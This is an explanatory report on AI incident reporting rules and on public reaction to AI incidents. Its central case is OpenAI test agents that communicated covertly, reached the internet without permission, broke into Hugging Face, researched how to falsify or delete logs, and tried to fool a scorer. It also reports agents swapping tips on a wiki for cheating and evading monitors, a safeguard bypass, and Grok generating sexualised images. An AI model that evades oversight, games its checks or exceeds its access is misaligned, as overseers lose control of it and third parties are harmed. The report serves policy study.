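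A warning about an incident has to go out within hours, but finding the cause can take weeks and requires more information. If a chatbot gives parents the wrong dose of a painkiller, pharmacists need to know only which chatbot it is and that nobody should rely on it for doses. An investigator wants the conversations, the version history and the changes in training. European law allows for both by letting a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

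Repairing a system can also destroy evidence of what went wrong. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the main reporting rule in the EU's AI Act, requires a provider to tell the authorities before its investigation alters a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The conflict between learning and blame is harder to resolve. A company that reports an injury may be sued, but the injury would probably have become public anyway. If it reports a near miss that nobody outside the company has noticed, it creates a new legal risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. However, a claimant's lawyer can still ask for the report.

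### Near misses and the example of aviation

Near misses are valuable because there are usually many more of them than injuries. Suppose an AI system in a group of hospitals orders the wrong dose 60 times a month, and pharmacists catch all but one in 120 of these errors. If the hospitals report only injuries, the first report will arrive after two months on average. If staff also report one near miss in ten, there will be about six reports in the first month. But if fear of lawsuits cuts the reporting rate to one near miss in 100, the first near-miss report will take about seven weeks on average, which is only slightly sooner than the first injury report.

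Aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain because its crew had misunderstood a clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts can call back with questions before removing the names. The analysts then issue warnings and add the anonymous reports to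 a public database. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, so people can still be held responsible for serious harm.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although collecting them is a normal part of detecting problems in other dangerous industries. Copying the aviation model would take care because NASA's system protects individuals, whereas most of the evidence about an AI near miss belongs to a company. A company that could escape penalties by reporting might take more risks. Anonymity is also harder to preserve when only a few companies train the most capable models. A confidential channel would probably work best for employees, who often see a problem first and have the most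 to lose by reporting it.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) said that its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the Article 55 duty.

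Both duties concern "serious incidents", which do not include near misses. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

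- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last of these requires no harm, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve one of a few listed dangers, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and help with weapons of mass destruction.

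New York's RAISE Act originally set its own thresholds, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a much shorter deadline than California's.

| Duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Authorities in the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
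| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice adds fixed limits | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The state government | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

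Article 73's reporting duty seems to be in force, but a provider has little to report on until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include the classification rules. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists the Act's general provisions as applying from August 2026.

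The duty for general-purpose models is stronger. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which has specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these as five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

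### Three cases

If an update makes a chatbot excessively agreeable, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, and nobody can show that it injured anyone, the developer does not have to report it. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under Article 73, and without serious harm there is no serious incident under Article 55. If a user were later hospitalised and the update had probably contributed, the developer would have to tell the AI Office, within 15 days if it followed the code. Neither American law would apply even then, because neither lists flattery as a danger. A fault can therefore reach hundreds of millions of people without any authority hearing of it. This is the best argument for requiring reports of smaller incidents too, because harms that look trivial individually can add up to severe harm.

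**A bypassed safeguard.** Researchers might get a model to help with hacking despite its safeguards, as Amazon's did with Claude Fable 5, without any known victim. None of the four duties clearly applies here either. The EU definition requires harm, and California's deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer, not a user who tricks the model. The code's five-day limit would probably matter only if somebody used the bypass to break into a computer system. Amazon's warning reached the government through the company's chief executive, and a formal channel for such reports might have led to a calmer decision.

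An agent that breaks into another company's systems is the most likely of these examples to be reportable. If its model is on the European market and the breach is serious, the code gives the developer five days to tell the AI Office. Article 73 would apply only if the agent were part of a high-risk system and caused one of the listed harms. In California, the developer would have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, but only if the break-in injured someone, caused a catastrophe or involved the kind of deception described above. From January, the developer would also have to report the same event to New York within 72 hours. The company whose systems were breached may have its own reporting duties, though it may not know whose agent was responsible. Under EU data protection law, for example, it normally has 72 hours to report a leak of personal data.

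### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it.

The breach happened during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. The investigation of the breach is the most thoroughly documented investigation of AI misbehaviour so far, but no member of the public was using the agents, so this is not an example of a deployed system surprising its users.

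#### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI gave its fullest account on 26 August, in a technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing |
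| 8 July | Agents start communicating again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |

OpenAI went public quickly once it had made the connection, but the failure came earlier and was mostly internal. The people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, although another team had seen some of this activity more than five weeks before. The responders' repairs also wiped the agents' message board, and they restarted the tests without realising what the board had been for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the technical report. Outside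 reporting rules cannot help much if a warning does not reach the right person inside the company. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls for clear processes within organisations for raising concerns.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

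OpenAI's description of the model also changed. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company attributed the breach to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model. In August, it said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never intended to release. This could matter legally because, as The Next Web points out, the duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale, and OpenAI says its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so the involvement of an unreleased model does not obviously free the company from a duty to report.

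California's deception clause might also apply. The agents researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that American transparency laws would not cover events like these.

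#### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

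The two accounts agree on most of what happened. Many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most carried on. They wasted much of their effort trying to get past a scoring check that OpenAI had never installed. OpenAI adds that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

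The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions online, whereas the METR team thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has an answer and is trying to learn how it will be scored. Both explanations support OpenAI's plan to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible.

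This agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because OpenAI supplied the data and its report drew partly on the outsiders' work. The METR team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

#### What access the outsiders had

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

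The investigators could not query the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It excluded the subjects that matter most for deciding who was responsible: the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether the company's safeguards and response had been adequate.

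OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but received about $400,000 worth of free computing, which they needed because there was far too much material to read themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They warned that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

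The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups such as METR depend on companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. The investigators had written in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their judgment calls but not their conclusions. Their openness is admirable, but what they disclosed supports Krueger's point.

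METR has called for deeper investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes some of the access these would need, such as being able to search the training data for similar behaviour and retrain a model without parts of that data to see what changes. Other experts want a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. An agency with its own budget and a legal right to the evidence would not depend on companies to invite it back.

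### When notice comes late

The Hugging Face victim at least discovered the breach itself. Nolan describes a different case, in which OpenAI agents, also during tests, spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to continue elsewhere.

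Independent researchers uncovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the problem. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer.

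The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report on the wiki but will not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Regulators could publish the dates of discovery and notification without revealing anything confidential.

The case involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was also a failure of notification. The access took place in June 2026 and came to light in August, but the government did not receive notice until 10 September, between ten and forty days after the discovery. Until a government knows about an intrusion, it cannot check its records or warn the people in them. A 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward only if the discovery came before 26 August. It would not have shortened the month or more between the access and the discovery, because a limit that starts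 at discovery gives no one a reason to discover the problem sooner.

### What a useful report contains

Sidhu and colleagues recommend asking at first only for what a reporter can reasonably know: which system was involved, how people were using it, what kind of harm occurred and roughly how much, and what might have caused it. Each answer should be marked as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body gives the report a number, so that it can link later reports to the first one, and stores everything in a form that computers can search.

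The Commission's form includes questions about when an incident started, ended and came to light, but the "end" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day people stopped being harmed. In the painkiller example, these could be weeks apart. A report should give both dates, and also when the developer first warned those affected.

An incident report should state how many people used the faulty version of a system and for how long, because the number of cases alone does not give the rate.

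Existing forms collect different information. The Commission asks for product and version numbers, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks more about the setting and whether several AI systems were interacting. The Commission's questions about who was affected focus on users. Hugging Face was not a user of the agents that attacked it, so a form like this could miss the main victim.

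Sidhu and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to count incidents. If a chatbot gives 40 parents the wrong dose every day for ten days, this could count as one incident, ten or 400. A company that counts each fault once will look much safer than a competitor that counts each wrong answer. The simplest solution is to count each fault as one incident and separately record how many times it occurred and how many people it affected. It can still be unclear where one incident ends and another begins. For example, the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May and the break-in in July could be two incidents or one that lasted two months.

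Near misses make comparisons harder still. If one country requires reports of them and another does not, the first will appear to have more dangerous AI, and a company operating in both will appear safer in the second. Counting near misses separately would solve part of this problem. Differences in classification cause less trouble, because if one scheme sorts incidents by cause and another by harm, a database can use both.

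### Objections from developers

The most serious objection to detailed reports is that they can reveal how a model works, expose users' private conversations or teach attackers a method that still works elsewhere. But a company can give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish a shorter account once it has fixed the problem. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI employee, points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

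The second objection is the burden of reporting. If every wrong answer required a report, a company with a billion responses a day would send the regulator more reports than it could read, and serious cases would be harder to find. This is a good argument against requiring immediate reports of everything, but regulators could still collect information about minor incidents. Developers could report serious harm within days and send monthly totals for near misses, with a few examples of each kind. They already keep much of this information for their own monitoring.

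OpenAI has also argued that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour, as PYMNTS reported in September, and has promised to publish its own framework. The argument is only partly convincing, because Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that a template for serious incidents involving general-purpose models had existed since November 2025. But OpenAI is right that nobody had agreed what to do about misbehaviour that causes no demonstrable harm, which the template doesn't cover.

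A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from looking for them. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents, files fewer reports and seems safer than a careful competitor. Regulators could counter this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and imposing smaller penalties when a company finds and reports a fault itself. They should also treat an unusually low number of reports as a reason to inspect.

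## Answering the public

Specialists have time to read a report to a regulator, but everyone else learns about an incident from headlines, friends and their own screens. How strongly the public reacts often has little to do with how many people the incident hurt. A developer that expects public reaction to match the number of people hurt will be slow to notice some serious harms, and may be surprised when a change it considers routine causes an uproar.

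### Why alarm does not track harm

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the early research on how people judge risks in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how well people could control them. Most of the ratings fell along two dimensions. Slovic called the first "dread", which is high when people feel they cannot control a hazard, when it could kill many at once, or when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a harm is new, invisible or delayed.

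The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed the number of deaths expected each year. When both groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first and experts put it 20th. The League's members ranked it higher because they worried about a disastrous year, even though they too expected nuclear power to kill few people in an average one.

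Slovic was also among the researchers who described how a reaction spreads. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, borrowed an idea from communications theory, in which each relay strengthens some parts of a message and drops others. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows the steps:

1. Something happens. A reactor partly melted down but released little radiation, and Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from it.
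2. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on part of what they have heard. Heavy coverage, disputes between experts and dramatic details all increase alarm. At Three Mile Island, there were reports that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days.
3. People work out what the event implies about the future, which the researchers call its "signal value". A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains. A small accident in a system that nobody seems to understand suggests that worse is coming.
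4. People act on that judgment by protesting, avoiding the technology or demanding new rules.
5. These actions cause secondary losses. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, and the whole industry faced stricter regulation and more opposition.

Secondary losses can also fall on competitors. When Switzerland recalled its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. An AI company therefore has a commercial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

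The same process can make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt and indoor radon, a radioactive gas, all of which kill people but get little news coverage. Growing dependence on a chatbot probably belongs in this group, because it happens gradually, with no single event to report or photograph.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested part of this theory by giving people balanced information and having each person pass a message to the next. Messages became more negative as they travelled, especially on a topic that people dreaded. Showing people the original information again did little to correct this. If conversations on social media work similarly, a developer that publishes a careful account three days late will have trouble undoing what people have already told each other.

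### When the public knows more

Kasperson and colleagues write that there is no "true" risk separate from how people experience it. They reject the idea, suggested by the word "amplification", that experts measure the real risk and the public then distorts it. But they set out to explain why people react strongly to risks that experts consider minor, so in practice they still use the experts' estimate as the baseline.

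The framework is also better at explaining reactions afterwards than at predicting them. If every relay can either strengthen or weaken a message, almost any outcome fits. The researchers admitted that their framework was not yet a theory. The image of a relay leaves out the fact that companies, campaigners and politicians often exaggerate or play down a risk on purpose.

A more practical criticism is that alarmed people may know something the experts don't. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the British government restricted the sale of sheep from the Cumbrian hills because rain had deposited radioactive caesium there. Officials told farmers the restrictions would last about three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. Their scientists had assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay, but the hills have peaty soil, where grass keeps taking it up. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed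 the farmers and found that they knew a great deal about local soils and grazing that the scientists had never asked about.

Chatbot users see conversations that no tester thought of. In April 2025, for example, they noticed GPT-4o's flattery after OpenAI's tests had missed it. Public alarm is a good reason to check for a fault, though it does not prove that one exists, and the details of the complaints suggest what to measure.

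### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. OpenAI considered GPT-5 more capable and less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Thousands of people protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o that week. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user described the change as losing a partner in a creative business without warning. Another, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The replacement itself harmed these users, however well GPT-5 did on tests.

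Lai thinks taking away people's choice turned private grief into collective protest. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% also made demands about rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. But only 31 posts described the change that way, and somebody who writes "forced" is already close to making an argument about rights. The result fits Lai's explanation but is weaker evidence for it than the size of the gap suggests.

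OpenAI also handled the change tactlessly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. That September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The switch was a safety measure, but users who had just fought to get GPT-4o back could see it as a second removal.

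The final retirement was more orderly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had a warmer style and more personality settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

Notice gave people time to prepare, but many used it to object, and the protest was larger than before. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and daily activity peaked around the February retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only about 2% of all the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

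Neither sample shows how common these feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. OpenAI's 0.1% has the opposite weakness of making a committed group look negligible. Out of 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. If the figure covers all ChatGPT users, and only one in 20 had a plan that offered GPT-4o, then 2% of those who could choose it did so every day.

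Keeping the old model indefinitely would have been a poor answer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. Lai instead proposes planned endings, with archives, temporary access to the old model and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. OpenAI could have done much of this in August 2025, but it removed the model and then restored it within days. That may have taught users that protest works, which would help explain why so many protested again in February.

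### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, where the people in the pictures could see them. Some of the images showed children.

The organisation AI Forensics examined posts from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81% appeared to be women, and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The ages were another AI model's estimates, and "minimal attire" can include an ordinary swimsuit, so these percentages do not show how many images were abusive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including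 roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Even if the total were ten times too high, Grok would have produced more than 25,000 sexualised images a day.

X first blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Early on, it also removed the media tab, which collected the pictures on Grok's account (Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*). On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but subscribers still could. About five days later, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters then tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised images of people,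 even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented.

Governments acted faster than usual. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported that the European Commission had ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images "disgusting", and X's owner, Elon Musk, accused the UK of seeking an excuse for censorship.

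Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists X's duties, which include reassessing the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to the service. X could have prevented most of the harm at that stage. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site.

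Nine months later, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued even a provisional finding. A fair procedure takes time, but a decision next year is of little use to someone whose picture is circulating today. In the meantime, the investigation did lead X to change its systems, after Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could still reach some pornography there. By October, Grok's developer had also stopped British users of the separate Grok chatbot from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

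Users of GPT-4o had chosen the product and could look for another. Most of the people in Grok's pictures had no say in whether anyone used it on them, and they could not protect themselves by closing an account. Lack of control is one of the reasons people dread a hazard, and here it was also a good reason to be angry.

Meta reversed course much faster in July 2026, when it withdrew a feature that drew on public Instagram photos days after launch, before many people could have come to rely on it. Early objections are especially valuable when the people at risk are not the users, so a developer should have a way to collect objections from people who have no account.

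### What surveys measure

Posts and protests show what the most committed people think. The best evidence of what everyone else thinks comes from surveys in which researchers choose whom to ask. In 2025, the Pew Research Center published two large ones, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* and *How People Around the World View AI*, and the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG published another, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*.

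| Survey | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults in the United States | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% both |
| Pew, early 2025 | About 28,000 adults in 25 countries | The same question | Medians: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% both |
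| Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | How willing are you to trust AI systems? | 46% willing |

Pew's question compares concern with excitement without measuring the strength of either. Someone who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited counts as "more concerned", as does someone who is terrified. The answers also vary widely by country. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited, about a third of the American share.

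Public concern about AI and use of it can change independently. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Over about the same time, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34% in Pew's surveys. ChatGPT's user numbers also more than doubled in the 18 months after its flattering update of April 2025. Some people presumably use AI because their employer expects it, and others find it useful but worry about what it does to society.

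A developer that sees steady use after an incident therefore can't conclude that people still trust the product. People may have stopped asking it about their health while still asking it for recipes, which the developer would see only by breaking down use by subject. A newspaper can't infer from a poll showing public worry that people are giving up AI products. All three surveys took place before the Grok scandal and the incidents of 2026, so they don't measure how the public reacted to those events.

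### Do visible accidents improve policy?

People who worry about AI sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to make governments act but short of a catastrophe. Three Mile Island is a natural test of this idea, because it was frightening but killed few people, if any.

Some of the response was useful. A presidential commission criticised the training of the plant's operators, who had misread what the reactor was doing. By the end of 1979, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from incidents. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had stuck open in the same way and operators had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades,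 though better equipment and experience probably contributed too.

The reaction to Three Mile Island also had harmful effects. Kasperson and colleagues note that operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. Public opposition also made nuclear power harder to expand. Where utilities burned coal instead, the air pollution killed people, and nobody connected those deaths with the accident. The accident was only part of the reason nuclear power expanded less, since American orders for new reactors had already collapsed by the late 1970s.

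Drug regulation is a clearer success. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether it was safe. The liquid in which the drug was dissolved was poisonous, and the medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The government could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A reform bill had been stalled in Congress since 1933, and in 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, used that requirement to keep thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

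The 1937 accident led to a good law largely because people had already worked out what the law should do, and because the accident was typical of the problem. The aviation reporting system that followed the 1974 TWA crash fits this pattern. Neither condition is guaranteed, and an accident can make policy worse in at least three ways.

One mistake is to overreact, as with the extra reactor restarts. Another is to react to the wrong risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 more deaths on the roads in a year. Similarly, an accident involving a chatbot could lead to strict rules for chatbots but no new rules for agents.

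The third is habituation. If alarm follows alarm and little happens to most people, they stop listening. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. By the autumn of 2026, the public had read about escaped agents, shelved models and bypassed safeguards for months, and people read each new story remembering that the last one had not visibly hurt them.

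The Grok scandal met the conditions for useful reform fairly well. The harm was plain, and governments were already working on rules against intimate deepfakes. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images. The scandal may have increased the pressure, but the timing alone does not prove this. No comparable event is likely to force action on slow harms such as emotional dependence.

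### What to tell people

When an incident becomes public, the developer should answer five questions: what it knows, what it doesn't know, who is affected, what they should do now and when the next update will come. For the chatbot that gave parents the wrong dose of a painkiller, a first notice could read:

> Since Tuesday's update, our chatbot has sometimes given doses of children's painkillers that are several times too high. We do not yet know how many people received a wrong dose. If you have asked about a child's dose since Tuesday, here or in another company's health app, do not use the answer. Check the packaging or ask a pharmacist. If your child has already taken the medicine, call a poison helpline now. We have switched off answers about doses. We will post again here at 6 p.m., even if we have learned nothing new.

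The developer could write this within an hour, before it understands the cause. Companies often hesitate to admit what they do not know, but admitting it seems to do little harm. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that giving a range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly. Vague words such as "there is some uncertainty" reduced trust more, so "between 20 and 60 parents" is better than "a limited number".

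A notice that names who is affected can alarm everyone else if it doesn't also explain why they are safe. Two days into the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. They had heard officials and experts contradict each other about the danger, and a father told that the air was unsafe for his toddler could reasonably wonder whether it was safe for him. The painkiller notice avoids some of this alarm by giving a date and a subject that people can check against their own conversations.

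In its first statement about Grok, X left nearly every question unanswered. It threatened the people making the pictures but did not tell the people in them how to get an image removed, or whether Grok could still make more. OpenAI did better when it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026 than when it removed the model the previous August, because it gave the date, its reasons and two weeks' notice. The protest in February was still larger than the one in August. Answering the public's questions helps people protect themselves and plan, but it will not persuade them to accept a decision they think is wrong.

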